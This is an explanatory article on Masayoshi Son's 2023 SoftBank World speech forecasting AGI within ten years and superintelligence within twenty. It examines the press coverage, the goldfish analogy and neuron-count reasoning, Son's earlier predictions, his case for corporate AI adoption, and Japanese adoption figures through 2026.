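# Masayoshi Son's 2023 SoftBank World speech forecasting artificial superintelligence

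## The speech of 4 October 2023 and how it was reported

On 4 October 2023 Masayoshi Son, the founder and chief executive of SoftBank Group, told a business audience in Tokyo that artificial general intelligence would arrive within ten years and artificial superintelligence within twenty. He predicted that the first would have ten times the combined intelligence of humanity, and the second ten thousand times. He concluded that Japanese companies had to adopt AI now or be left behind.

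Son, born in 1957, founded SoftBank in 1981 as a software distributor in Japan. It grew through broadband and mobile telephony into SoftBank Group, a holding company known abroad mainly for its technology investments, above all an early stake in the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The group's Japanese telecoms subsidiary, SoftBank Corp., hosts a yearly conference for its business customers called SoftBank World. The 2023 conference ran from 4 to 6 October and was the first since 2019 with an in-person audience (SoftBank, 2023).

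SoftBank had just posted massive losses two years in a row, according to a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo on the news site Nordot. In June 2023, *'I am chatting with ChatGPT every day'* (Gordon, 2023) reported that the group's investment funds alone had lost $32 billion the previous year. Son had also gone through a personal slump. In *Going on the Offensive to Lead the Information Revolution* (2023), a message to investors, he described wondering in autumn 2022 how many working years he had left, then settling on a larger ambition, to be "an architect in support of the future of humanity". Money for that ambition came in September 2023, only weeks before the speech, when SoftBank listed Arm, the British chip designer it had bought in 2016, on the Nasdaq. *Awakening the AGI God* (Colquhoun, 2023) put the proceeds at $4.87 billion. The keynote was Son's first public appearance in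 months, according to a report, apparently by Bloomberg, that ran in India in Mint as *Adopt AI, or Japan will be left behind again* (2023) and in Tokyo in The Japan Times.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly every intellectual task a person can do. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI far beyond human intelligence. The singularity is the moment when AI overtakes human intelligence, and Reuters noted that Son had mostly used this term before that day. SoftBank did not use the terms consistently. *How AGI Differs from Traditional AI* (2023), an explainer by SoftBank's news editors from that December, describes AGI as human-like intelligence and reserves the surpassing of humans for ASI. AGI as Son defined it surpasses people in almost every field, so it is closer to the explainer's ASI. Timetables within the company also differed. Junichi Miyakawa,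 the president of SoftBank Corp., suggested in his own keynote on the day of Son's talk that the singularity might come as soon as 2025.

### The talk in order

SoftBank Group has a webcast page for Son's keynote of the following year, *Masayoshi Son's Keynote in SoftBank World 2024* (2024), but long accounts of the 2023 talk are harder to find. The fullest written account is probably Kita City's *アントレプレナーの生き方（5）* (2024) ("An entrepreneur's way of life, part 5"), a school newsletter from a Tokyo ward that profiles Son and gives long stretches of the talk in quotation marks. It is second-hand and clearly selective, since it omits Son's complaint about companies that ban ChatGPT, which several reporters treated as the main point of the speech. But it agrees closely with the wire reports where they overlap. It lists the same things that AGI would change besides industry (education, attitudes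 to life, society, human relations) as Kyodo does, in the same order, and it includes the remark, quoted by Reuters, that AI now learns by itself. The newsletter's Japanese wording is therefore fairly trustworthy, and press reports can fill the gaps.

Son began by showing a picture of a goldfish and asking whether it could understand "abc" if somebody tried to teach it the word. He then presented a short theory of intelligence. In his account, the strength of an intelligence depends on its hardware, which in an animal means the number of neurons, and its software, which means learning. For AI, the hardware is chips and the software is training and inference, the step in which a trained system applies what it has learned.

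Son then asked who in the hall knew what AGI was, and hardly any hands went up. He told the audience that the first thing to understand was that their not knowing was ヤバイ (*yabai*), slang for something between "bad" and "dangerous". He defined AGI as 人類叡智総和の10倍, "ten times the sum of human wisdom". He said AI had already surpassed people at particular things such as chess and shogi, a related Japanese board game, and that AGI would surpass them in nearly all fields 今後10年以内, "within the next ten years".

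In the demonstration that followed, ChatGPT recognised a picture and explained how to repair a bicycle. Son used it to introduce generative AI, which produces text, images, music or code, and to answer the common objection that AI cannot become cleverer than people because people program it. He replied that generative AI is not a program, and that it learns for itself, in real time, from public data and companies' private data, and reasons on that basis. This is a reasonably good rebuttal, because engineers write the training procedure but the resulting abilities emerge from the data, so human authorship of the code does not limit AI to human ability. It does not show that AI will surpass humanity, or when. "In real time" also overstated what ChatGPT could do in 2023. Its makers trained it in advance, and although it could read company documents that a user supplied, its underlying model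 did not go on learning from them.

After a passage on the Japanese companies that had missed the internet, Son said that SoftBank Group should become the group that makes the most use of AI in the world. Staff had already sent more than 100,000 proposals to an internal contest for AI ideas. Kita City then lists the uses that Son foresaw in a world with AGI:

- Cars and other transport would run entirely by themselves.
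- Shops and restaurants would match supply to demand completely, drawing on every kind of data.
- Call centres would read a customer's emotions and fit the answer to the person.
- Investors would pick the best strategy out of trillions of simulations.
- Doctors would tailor treatment to each patient's genes.

These examples are mostly improvements to existing businesses, such as better stock control for a restaurant chain. An intelligence ten times that of all humanity, the kind Son had just forecast, would presumably do more. But the audience was made up of corporate customers, who could use these examples in their own companies.

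Son discussed ASI only near the end of the speech. He said that an intelligence ten thousand times the human total would come ten years after AGI. He described the gap as 人間対サルではなくて、人間対金魚, "not human against monkey but human against goldfish", citing a count of neurons. In the opening, he had used the goldfish as an example of a creature that could not learn abc; here it represented people.

Son closed by setting the singularity against the four billion years of life on Earth, saying it would come within the next ten. He said that how people, companies and countries thought during that crossover decade would decide what became of them, and that it was no time for small debates. Desire had always driven human evolution, he said, and a strong desire would build the future together with AGI, as an ally and not an enemy. He ended by presenting a choice between using AI and becoming 時代に取り残される金魚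 ("a goldfish left behind by the times"), followed by the call 日本よ、目覚めよ ("Japan, wake up").

### What the press chose

Kyodo's report opened with the appeal to companies, quoting Son's warning of "a critical difference" in competitiveness between firms that embrace AI and firms that do not. It then covered the bans on ChatGPT and reached AGI only in the second half. The Bloomberg text in Mint also opened with Son imploring the audience to adopt AI early, and described him waving his arms in frustration that more than 70% of Japanese firms were banning generative AI or considering a ban. AP's *SoftBank’s Son says AI will surpass human intelligence in a decade* put both the forecast and the appeal in its opening sentence. It also included the image that the Japanese business audience perhaps felt most keenly, of ending up "like an old, shuttered high street".

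Reuters emphasized Son's timeline. Its first version, *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son says artificial general intelligence will come* (Bridge, 2023), was two sentences long and reported little beyond his forecast of AGI within ten years and the tenfold claim. The longer version explained that the forecast was news because Son had talked about the singularity for years without giving a timeline.

The Wall Street Journal's report reached many readers through other outlets. PYMNTS, a site that covers the payments industry, summarized it in *SoftBank CEO*, which highlights the goldfish in its bowl and Son's question to the audience, "Do you want to be a goldfish?" The goldfish then appeared in the headlines of Fortune's *Softbank’s CEO says you’ll end up like a mindless goldfish* (2023) and Business Insider's *Softbank chief says that those who don't adopt AI are 'goldfish'* (2023). Both also reported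 that Son had called AI's doubters "hallucinators", a play on the term for chatbots making things up.

| Report | When AGI comes | ASI forecast | Goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, longer version | within 10 years | in 20 years, 10,000 times | absent |
| AP | in 10 years | absent | absent |
| Kyodo, on Nordot | in around 10 years | absent | absent |
| PYMNTS, after the Journal | by the end of the decade | absent | people who choose not to use AI |
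| Fortune | in less than 10 years, and also by 2030 | absent | people who resist AI |
| Business Insider | by 2030 | absent | people who refuse AI |

The superintelligence forecast was the boldest claim in the speech, but it got very little attention. Reuters reported it halfway through its article. Two commentaries that drew on several reports also included it, one by Colquhoun and the other Maruccia's *SoftBank CEO says artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be here*, on the technology site TechSpot. The AP and Kyodo reports did not mention ASI.

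### Ten years or 2030

"By 2030" and "within ten years" are different forecasts. Ten years from the October 2023 speech is October 2033, so the second could still come true if the first did not.

The evidence favours ten years. The phrase appears in the Japanese account, and AP quotes Son as saying that AGI would exceed humanity's total intelligence "by 10 times in 10 years". SoftBank's December explainer also refers to a keynote at the conference about AGI's effect on every industry within the next ten years. Son told shareholders at SoftBank Group's annual meeting in June 2024 that the public line had been AGI within about ten years, and that this was a modest, conservative figure, according to the meeting transcript, *第44回定時株主総会* (2024).

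The year 2030, by contrast, traces back to a single report in the Journal where outlets name a source. Business Insider credits the Journal for the year, and PYMNTS credits it for "by the end of the decade". Fortune names no source for the year, but follows it with the same details that PYMNTS took from the Journal, a complete change to self-driving vehicles and discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Fortune also gives "less than 10 years" one paragraph earlier, without noting the difference. TechSpot has ten years in its headline and 2030 in its text. The most likely cause is confusion between "within a decade" and "by the end of the decade", which sound similar in English but in late 2023 referred to dates about three years apart.

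Son may have mentioned 2030 in passing or had it on a slide, since the newsletter abridges the talk. That year would also be consistent with Son telling the same shareholders that his real expectation had been earlier than ten years. Still, the forecast Son stood by in public, and the fair one to test, is AGI by October 2033 and ASI by October 2043.

### Who the goldfish is

In the reports that follow the Journal's account, the goldfish represents a person who declines to use AI. PYMNTS adds that people who avoid AI would come to differ from those who use it as apes differ from humans, and Fortune says those who refuse it would become "apelike". On this reading, the goldfish comparison is a threat that people can escape, and so stay human, by adopting AI.

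The Japanese account mainly presents a different comparison, between all of humanity and ASI, with a gap as wide as the one between a goldfish and a person today. A company can't close that gap by adopting AI. Even if it uses AI in every department, its employees still have human brains, and compared with an intelligence ten thousand times the human total, they are goldfish just as much as the employees of a company that banned ChatGPT.

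Son used the goldfish comparison both for people who refuse AI and for humans in general beside ASI. His closing line about a goldfish left behind by the times closely matches the Journal's reading, so the Western headlines were not mistranslations. They did leave out the comparison with ASI, and the table above suggests how. The three outlets there that printed the goldfish left out ASI and its factor of ten thousand, while Reuters printed the factor and left out the goldfish. Colquhoun and Maruccia included both, but they too applied the goldfish comparison only to people who doubt AI or will not invest in it. The comparison between humans and ASI has lasted longer in Son's own talks. A later headline in The Standard, *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish*, includes it without mentioning people who refuse AI.

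The two readings are also in tension, and Son did not reconcile them in the speech. If the gap between humanity and ASI will be far larger than the gap between any two companies, he needed a further argument for why companies should urgently adopt chatbots in 2023. He connected the two readings by presenting AI as an ally, and Kyodo quoted him as saying, "It's our friend and partner." That is a hope about how a far superior intelligence would treat people, and he gave no argument for it in the reported parts of the speech.

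### Doubts in the coverage

Reporters expressed their reservations mostly by citing Son's record. Reuters recalled his shrewd bets and spectacular flops, and technology predictions that had proved both right and wrong. It also reported a more cautious forecast from Rene Haas, the chief executive of Arm, who spoke at the event by video and said only that AGI should come in his lifetime. Son said he was probably the only person who expected AGI within a decade. That was untrue, and Fortune and Colquhoun both cited well-known figures who had given earlier dates.

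Fortune placed Son between two kinds of critic. Some, including Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, thought the technology was much further off. Clegg had called many current systems "quite stupid". Others thought it was close and were frightened. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern neural networks, had said that machines would become much more intelligent than people and had asked, "How do we survive that?" Reports of Son's speech barely mention that kind of danger. AP and Kyodo do mention the leaks of company data that made Japanese firms hesitate, and the disinformation, privacy and copyright problems that Prime Minister Fumio Kishida had raised at a forum in Kyoto three days earlier.

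Colquhoun, writing for a site aimed at data professionals in Asia, went furthest, calling AGI "the stuff of science fiction" and citing William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia. But Dally had told a US Senate hearing that *uncontrollable* AGI was science fiction, because people would always decide how much power to give it. His claim was about control, so it doesn't count against Son's date. Colquhoun made a stronger point in noting that SoftBank had a financial stake in the forecast, since Arm's shares were already below their listing price and a deal with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was reportedly under discussion. Maruccia also read the speech as a push for more investment in AI.

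Reporters in this coverage repeated "ten times" and "10,000 times" without asking what the numbers meant. They wrote as if humanity's combined intelligence were a measured quantity, though Son had given no unit for it.

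## The two forecasts: ten times and ten thousand times human intelligence

Son predicted that by October 2033 AGI would surpass people in nearly all fields and have ten times humanity's combined intelligence, and that by October 2043 ASI would have ten thousand times as much as humanity. One difficulty is that he gave no unit for measuring intelligence. Another is that an AGI with ten times the intelligence of all humanity would be far more capable than what most people mean by the term.

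AGI usually means AI roughly as able as a capable person, and SoftBank's own explainer uses the term this way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made that word familiar, applies it to any intellect that far outperforms people at practically everything they care to think about. An AI with ten times the intelligence of all people together would easily qualify. By that definition, Son forecast superintelligence for 2033 and something a thousand times greater for 2043, and he gave no separate date for human-level AI. If the strongest AI in 2033 can only match a good professional, Son will have been wrong, even though most people who forecast AGI for that year will have been right.

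### The argument from the goldfish

Son's reasoning, as Kita City reports it, comes to this:

1. The strength of an intelligence depends on its hardware and on what it has learned.
2. AI now learns for itself, so the abilities of its makers do not limit it.
3. A goldfish has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as a person.
4. Within twenty years AI will have ten thousand times humanity's combined intelligence.
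5. So within twenty years people will stand to AI as goldfish now stand to people.

The fourth step does not follow from anything before it. The goldfish comparison helps an audience picture a factor of ten thousand, but it gives no reason to expect AI to reach that level, by 2043 or at all.

The claim about hardware and learning is sound but limited. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) showed that bigger networks trained on more data perform better. But it also found that a tenfold increase in computing power cuts a model's prediction error by only about a tenth, so it would be rash to equate ten times the hardware with ten times the intelligence.

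Son had already made one forecast from hardware alone. In *SoftBank's Next 30-Year Vision*, which he presented to shareholders in 2010, he estimated that the human cerebrum has about 30 billion cells, treated each cell as a switch like a transistor, and calculated that a single chip would have more than 30 billion transistors in 2018. He was nearly right about the chips. Nvidia's largest processor had about 21 billion transistors in 2018 and 54 billion in 2020. But although transistors then outnumbered the cells in his estimate, no AI in 2020 could match a person across the full range of mental tasks.

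Son's point about self-learning also goes back to 2010, when he described "brain computers" that would program themselves, though he was then looking up to 300 years ahead. It answers an objection that was already weak by 2023. In 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero program had taught itself chess and shogi by playing against itself, and it went on to beat the strongest existing programs. AI has since proved theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, so this step in Son's argument now looks sound.

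### What a neuron count leaves out

The usual figure for the human brain, 86 billion neurons, is based on four brains. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) reworked the data, added a later study of five elderly women, and concluded that the average could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. For Son's ten-thousand-fold ratio to hold, a goldfish would need between 6 and 10 million neurons.

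Few counts exist for whole goldfish brains, so the estimate has to rely on other fish. In *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes*, Estienne, Simion and colleagues (2024) counted all the brain cells, including neurons, in 11 species. The zebrafish, a relative of the goldfish that weighs less than a gram, had 8.9 million, which would make Son's ratio almost exact. A tetra of about four grams had 26 million and a trout 101 million. Most goldfish are bigger than the tetra, so they probably have a few tens of millions of brain cells. The true ratio is therefore more likely one to a few thousand, which puts Son's figure within a factor of ten or so.

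The number of neurons in a whole brain is not a reliable measure of intelligence. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human number. By Son's method, the elephant should be three times as intelligent as a person. But 97.5% of those neurons were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, and the elephant's cerebral cortex had only 5.6 billion, against about 16 billion in a human one. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues concluded that the number of neurons in the cortex is what matters for intelligence.

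That fix works for the elephant but not for the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* reports that the whale has twice as many neurons as people do in the neocortex, the main part of the cortex. The fix would not help Son either, because fish have no neocortex and he could not calculate the ratio he needs.

Wiring seems to matter as well. The six-bar wrasse, a reef fish, has about 117 million brain cells, not many more than a trout. Yet some of these wrasses smash food too large for them against a hard surface. Biologists have seen this kind of tool use in no other family of bony fish. In another tool-using wrasse, Estienne and colleagues traced thick bundles of fibres between the upper forebrain and a structure lower in the brain, but found none in the trout.

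Son also somewhat underrated goldfish. *Small-scale environmental enrichment and exercise enhance learning and spatial memory* reports that goldfish learned to follow visual cues through a maze, and that six months in a tank with toys, plants and a current improved their learning. This fits Son's own view that learning matters as well as hardware, though he left learning out of the goldfish comparison.

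### Two sums

Going from ten times humanity's combined intelligence to ten thousand times is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, so AI would have to double its intelligence about once a year for the whole decade. In his 2010 vision, Son expected computing power to grow a millionfold in 30 years, or a hundredfold in ten. At that pace, even if intelligence rose in proportion to computing power, better software would have to provide the remaining tenfold increase.

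Son forecast ASI as a multiple of all humanity's intelligence, but his goldfish comparison sets one animal against one person, at a ratio of one to ten thousand. He did not mention the change, which makes a difference of a factor of eight billion. If intelligence simply added up across eight billion people, ASI would have 80 trillion times the intelligence of one person. An AI that exceeded one person's intelligence by the goldfish ratio would have the intelligence of only ten thousand people, far less than even the AGI that Son expected ten years before ASI.

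Intelligence probably doesn't add up across individuals. Several thousand goldfish have as many neurons between them as one person, but no shoal of them will learn *abc*. One could use this point to defend Son, but it would also mean that humanity's combined intelligence is not a sum, which makes it unclear what ten times as much of it would be.

Bostrom's book suggests one way to make sense of the phrase, because he distinguishes systems that think better than people from systems that are powerful because many minds work together. Eighty billion copies of a human-level AI running at once would be ten times humanity by headcount, and engineers could work out whether the world's chips could run them. Such a workforce would transform the economy, but each copy would be about as clever as the people it worked with, so the goldfish comparison would not apply.

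### Who else expected it

Many others, some of them in Son's own group, also expected AGI in the usual sense within a decade, though Son thought he was alone. Miyakawa suggested 2025 for the singularity, in place of the older date of 2045 from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. According to SoftBank's account, Miyakawa linked the earlier date to graphics processors overtaking central processors, and thought that hardware at that level could lead to AGI. Kurzweil had also been predicting human-level AI by 2029 since the 1990s.

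Fortune's report on the speech cited Elon Musk, who had warned of AI "vastly smarter" than any human as early as 2025, and Hinton, who thought developers were "very close" to machines that surpass people. It also quoted the neuroscientist Christina Maher, a sceptic who did not expect human-level AI "anytime soon". Haas's forecast of AGI in his lifetime could mean thirty years or more, and an early version of the Reuters report called him "more circumspect" than Son. If Son meant AGI at ten times humanity's combined intelligence, he may have been alone in his forecast, since the others compared machines with people rather than with a multiple of humanity's combined intelligence.

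The earliest of these dates have passed, and 2025 ended without an AI vastly smarter than any human. Miyakawa returned to his own forecast in October 2024. In SoftBank's *AI Will Drive Value Creation*, he suggested that AI might already have reached the singularity, though he cited no test there that AI had passed. He also forecast Son's tenfold AGI "within a few years" and ASI perhaps within ten years.

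### Son's earlier dates

Son had been giving timelines for years before the 2023 speech, although Reuters reported that it was his first. In June 2016, according to The Washington Times (2016), he told shareholders that AI would change the world within three decades and that he would stay on as chief executive to prepare the company for the singularity. In February 2017 he told a telecoms congress in Barcelona that computers would exceed human intelligence within 30 years, according to Pressman's Fortune article *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (2017). Reuters' report on the same talk, *SoftBank Predicts Big Things for ARM’s Internet of Things Business* (2017), describes a 30-year vision of computers with an IQ of 10,000, against 100 for the average person. Son repeated the IQ figure and the 30-year timeline in Riyadh that October, according to Liao's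 *AI Will Have IQ of 10,000 in About 30 Years* (2017).

Son's forecast was less definite in 2017. SoftBank Group's *Annual Report 2017* (2017) predicts on one page that AI will overtake people "within the next few decades" and on another, in Son's own message, "within this century". His July 2023 message to investors, written about ten weeks before the speech, contained most of the forecast. In it, he wrote that AI would surpass the collective intelligence of humans within the next decade, and that AI with at least 10,000 times the sum of human intelligence was "only a few decades away". In October he added the factor of ten for AGI and the twenty-year date for ASI.

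| When Son spoke or wrote | What he forecast | Compared with | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | more transistors on a chip than cells in a brain | one person | 2018 |
| February 2017 | an IQ of 10,000 | one person, at 100 | about 2047 |
| July 2023 | AI beyond collective human intelligence | all humanity | within a decade |
| July 2023 | at least 10,000 times human intelligence | all humanity | a few decades |
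| October 2023 | AGI, at 10 times | all humanity | October 2033 |
| October 2023 | ASI, at 10,000 times | all humanity | October 2043 |

Son used the figure of 10,000 in both 2017 and 2023, but its meaning changed. In 2017 it was an IQ score, which ranks a person against other people and has no sensible meaning at 10,000. Read as a simple multiple of the average score of 100, it made the machine a hundred times as intelligent as an average person, though Pressman reported a thousand times from the same speech. By 2023 it was a multiple of all humanity's intelligence, which is 80 trillion times one person's if individual intelligence can be added up. Son is unlikely to have derived the figure from the goldfish neuron count he used to explain it to the 2023 audience, because he was already using it six years earlier. He had also used a different animal before, and Quartz reported that in 2010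 he compared people to amoebas beside the computers of a century later.

Reuters judged that Son's predictions about the mobile internet had largely come true, but those about the Internet of Things, the network of connected everyday objects, had not. In Barcelona he had promised about a trillion Arm chips for such objects over 20 years, an average of 50 billion a year. According to his 2023 message, manufacturers had shipped 258 billion Arm-based chips of all kinds in the company's history by the end of 2022. The trillion is not due until 2037, but it is well behind schedule. This prediction is the more relevant precedent for the AI forecasts because it also gave a number and a date.

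### The AGI forecast in December 2026

Just over three of the ten years have passed, and AI has advanced very quickly. METR, which tests AI models, tracks the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This length was about an hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that it had reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly software work.

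Progress in mathematics was faster still. In November 2026 a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

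The same models still fail at things that people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues set 18 models 544 questions that are simple for people. The five best answered at least 96% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right on every repeated try and close variant of a question. Most errors came from misreading images. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees on any task, though two reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings.

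AI does not yet surpass people in nearly all fields, the part of Son's definition that anyone can check. It has beaten the best mathematicians at their own problems but cannot yet replace a research analyst. If progress continues at roughly its present pace, this part of the forecast looks more likely than not to come true by October 2033, nearly seven years from now. The case for it is much stronger than it was in 2023.

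No existing test, however, could confirm the factor of ten. An exam has a maximum score, and a perfect score on *Humanity's First Exam* would only show that a model handles easy questions as reliably as a person. METR compares a model with one skilled worker at a time, and even a task length of 10,000 hours would equal only about five years of one person's work.

The proofs come closest, since generations of mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis without success. They show that AI can do something in one field that humanity had not, but not how many times more intelligent it is. Measuring that would require a scale with a true zero and equal steps, like the one for weight, and psychologists do not have one even for a single person. Humanity's total would also keep changing. People now do much of their thinking with AI's help, and Son did not say whether that counts towards the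 total.

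## The argument that companies must adopt AI or be left behind

Many people in Son's audience could decide whether to let their staff use ChatGPT. He wanted to persuade them to allow it, and he argued mainly from history.

In Kita City's account, Son recalled that many Japanese companies once ranked among the ten most valuable in the world, but were overtaken by companies that embraced the internet, such as Google, Amazon and Apple. He argued that the internet had so far changed only advertising and retail, while AGI would change every industry, so a country that failed to adopt it would lose far more. According to Mint, Son said that Japan must not lose another three decades, yet more than 70% of its companies were banning generative AI or considering a ban. He compared this to telling people not to drive a car or use electricity, and called on Japan to wake up.

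### The lesson of the internet

In 1989 seven of the world's ten most valuable companies were Japanese, so Son was right about the top ten. But five of the seven were banks, and a bubble in shares and property had inflated their value. The Tokyo stock market lost more than half its value between the end of 1989 and the summer of 1992, before most people had heard of the World Wide Web. The internet helps explain why American technology companies later reached the top and Japanese ones did not, but it does not explain why the Japanese banks fell.

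The new leaders also had little in common with the companies in Son's audience. Google and Amazon began as internet businesses, and a manufacturer did not become a giant by setting up a website in the 1990s. The precedent therefore applies better to people who found or own AI companies than to people who use AI in an existing business. Son himself profited from the internet as an owner. *Billionaire VC Masayoshi Son says ChatGPT moves him to tears*, by Shin (2023), reports that a large investment in Yahoo in 1995 briefly made him the richest man in the world.

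A more modest version of the lesson holds up better. Many shops did lose customers to online sellers, and Son's image of the shuttered high street fits them. He also understated how far the internet had spread beyond advertising and retail. PayPay, SoftBank's mobile payment service, had more than 57 million registered users by April 2023, according to the transcript of SoftBank Group's June shareholder meeting, *第 43 回定時株主総会* (2023).

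At the same meeting, a shareholder doubted that SoftBank could reach the world's top ten by 2040, a goal in its 30-year vision. Son replied that even this had come to seem petty to him. Less than four months later, he cited the loss of such rankings as a warning to other companies.

### The companies that banned ChatGPT

The 70% figure probably comes from a survey that the polling firm OnePoll conducted for BlackBerry, the Canadian security software company, of 2,000 IT decision-makers in eight countries, including Japan. BlackBerry's *75% of Organizations Worldwide Set to Ban ChatGPT and Generative AI Apps* (2023) appeared eight weeks before the speech and, like Son, combined companies that were banning generative AI with those only considering a ban. The 75% covers all eight countries, and the press release gives no separate figure for Japan.

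The category was very broad. Computer Weekly's *Many UK organisations considering ChatGPT bans on employee devices* broke down the British answers:

| Ban in place or under consideration | Share of British respondents |
|---|---|
| only on employees' own devices | 26% |
| only on company devices | 23% |
| on both | 17% |
| none | 34% |

Two thirds of the British respondents therefore counted as banning ChatGPT or considering a ban, but only 17% had banned it, or were considering banning it, on both kinds of device. If the Japanese answers followed a similar pattern, it is misleading to read "more than 70%" as the share of companies where nobody could use AI.

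The survey also gives little support to the idea that Japan in particular was falling behind. A Japanese share of just over 70% would be slightly below the average for the eight countries. Many people in Japan had not yet begun to consider a ban. PwC's *生成AIに関する実態調査2023* (2023) surveyed more than 1,000 people working in a wide range of Japanese industries and found that 54% did not know what generative AI was.

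Son called the bans "the biggest problem for Japanese companies", according to Nordot. The companies mainly feared data leaks, which was reasonable in 2023. The Decoder's *75% of companies consider banning ChatGPT and generative AI services* reported that 67% of the managers behind the eight-country figure cited data protection and privacy, and 57% cited their company's reputation. It added that OpenAI had long trained its models on what people typed into ChatGPT and had only recently let them opt out. Son's speech could have added to this worry, because he said AI learns in real time from companies' private data.

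The Decoder expected the bans to be temporary, since Microsoft was already selling a version of ChatGPT with better privacy protection. Son's comparison to refusing electricity does not fit a company that waited a few months for such a product. Cars and electricity also came into general use with licences, insurance and wiring rules, so his comparison supports using AI under rules more than using it without them.

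The Japanese government took roughly this position. AP reported that Kishida was concerned about disinformation, privacy and copyright, but saw great potential in generative AI and hoped it would make life more convenient. The Group of Seven had agreed to promote reliable AI at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023, and Japan wanted to help write the international rules. Son was therefore arguing with cautious managers rather than a government that wanted to keep AI out.

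SoftBank Corp.'s Miyakawa made a related comparison a year later, arguing that Britain had held back its own car industry with rules meant to protect jobs in stagecoaches and railways (SoftBank, 2024). He saw the same reluctance in companies that were slow to adopt AI. But unlike a national law, a company's ban on ChatGPT binds only its own staff, and managers can lift it as soon as a safer product appears.

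### A friend, not an enemy

Son answered the companies' fears by calling AI a friend and partner and asking why anyone would ban it. This does not address the risk of a leak. An employee can still give away a trade secret by pasting it into a helpful chatbot if the company that runs the chatbot stores the text.

The claim matters more for superintelligence, and Son had described something that people might not be able to control. In June 2023 he told shareholders about intelligent robots that would design and build more of themselves without human programming, connected to a machine he compared to an all-knowing, all-powerful god. He promised in the same talk that this machine would protect humanity from disease and disaster, but gave no reason why it would choose to.

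He came closer to giving one in July. Son (2023), in *CEO Message*, acknowledged that unconstrained AI "could have devastating consequences" if people abused it, and called for rules against abuse but not over-regulation. He added that the ability to reason would ensure that AI operated safely and served only peaceful purposes. But reasoning helps a system achieve whatever goal it has, so better reasoning would make a system with a harmful goal more dangerous. Son was also mainly worried about people misusing AI, which is a different problem from AI pursuing its own goals.

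### Advice with or without AGI

Son's advice could be right even if AGI never arrives, because a company gains if a chatbot saves its sales team an hour a day on reports. SoftBank had made much the same claim before it began to talk about AGI. At the group's results presentation in November 2023, its chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, recalled that SoftBank had been saying for seven or eight years that AI would redefine every industry (SoftBank Group, *2024 年 3 月期 第 2 四半期 決算説明会*, 2023).

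It is less obvious that adopting AI early would help a company once AGI arrives. Suppose one insurer trains its staff on ChatGPT in 2023 and a rival waits until 2033. If AGI can then do nearly every task better than people, the rival can have it set up the new systems, and the first insurer's ten years of practice with chatbots may give it little advantage. The rival might have gone out of business by then, but ordinary AI would have been the cause, not AGI.

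The best argument for starting early is probably about data. Son expected AGI to learn from companies' private records as well as public information, and a company that has spent years organizing its records would have more usable data to give it. Staff also need time to learn which tasks they can safely hand over to AI. These are good reasons to start now, though they would be almost as good if AGI were thirty years away.

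The predicted date matters much more to an investor, who has to decide what to buy and when, than to a restaurant chain, which can wait to see whether a tool works before paying. Goto said SoftBank should look ten years ahead and work backwards to what it could do now, which makes sense for a group buying robotics companies and financing new chips.

### Japanese companies since 2023

Bans on generative AI, which Son called the biggest problem for Japanese companies, are now rare in Japan. The research firm Teikoku Databank surveyed 10,312 companies in March 2026, and only 0.4% said they banned it, according to Kyodo News' *Over 60% of Japanese firms with more than 1,000 workers use generative* (2026). That figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 70%, because Teikoku Databank did not count companies that were only considering a ban, and it included very small businesses.

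Companies have dropped bans on generative AI faster than they have started using it. Teikoku Databank found that 34.5% of companies used it, rising to 63.6% among those with more than 1,000 employees. The Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, found that 44.0% of companies had introduced it, up from 22.6% a year earlier, according to Media Innovation's *生成AI導入企業44.0%へ倍増も個人利用が先行、文書作成に用途集中 公開調査6件の統合分析* (2026). PwC reported about 90% in a six-country comparison, covered in クラウド Watch's *日本の生成AI活用、9割普及も効果は足踏み* (2026). These figures differ too much to give a single adoption rate, and they depend heavily on whom each survey includes.

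Fear of leaks has outlasted the bans. TechTargetジャパン's *IT業界の過半数が「AI化」未着手 導入が進まない“真犯人”は？* (August 2026) still described it as an obstacle and reported that more than half of the IT industry had yet to start adopting AI.

So far, AI has mostly saved companies time. Nearly 90% of the users in Teikoku Databank's survey reported benefits such as greater efficiency, and the most common use was writing, summarising and proofreading. Smaller companies seemed to benefit more, probably because they were short of staff. The IPA concluded that companies still had to go beyond efficiency to new products and ways of doing business, as reported in クラウド Watch's *国内企業のAI導入は広がる一方、新たな価値創出やビジネス変革への発展が課題に* (2026).

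The most direct evidence on competitiveness comes from a survey by Members, a Japanese digital services company, of 1,003 executives and managers involved with AI at companies with at least 500 employees. More than 70% reported that AI had reduced the work needed, but fewer than 10% reported higher sales or profits, according to クラウド Watch's *企業のAI活用効果、「工数削減」は7割超も「売上・利益増」は1割未満* (2026). The "critical difference" Son predicted between companies is therefore hard to see so far.

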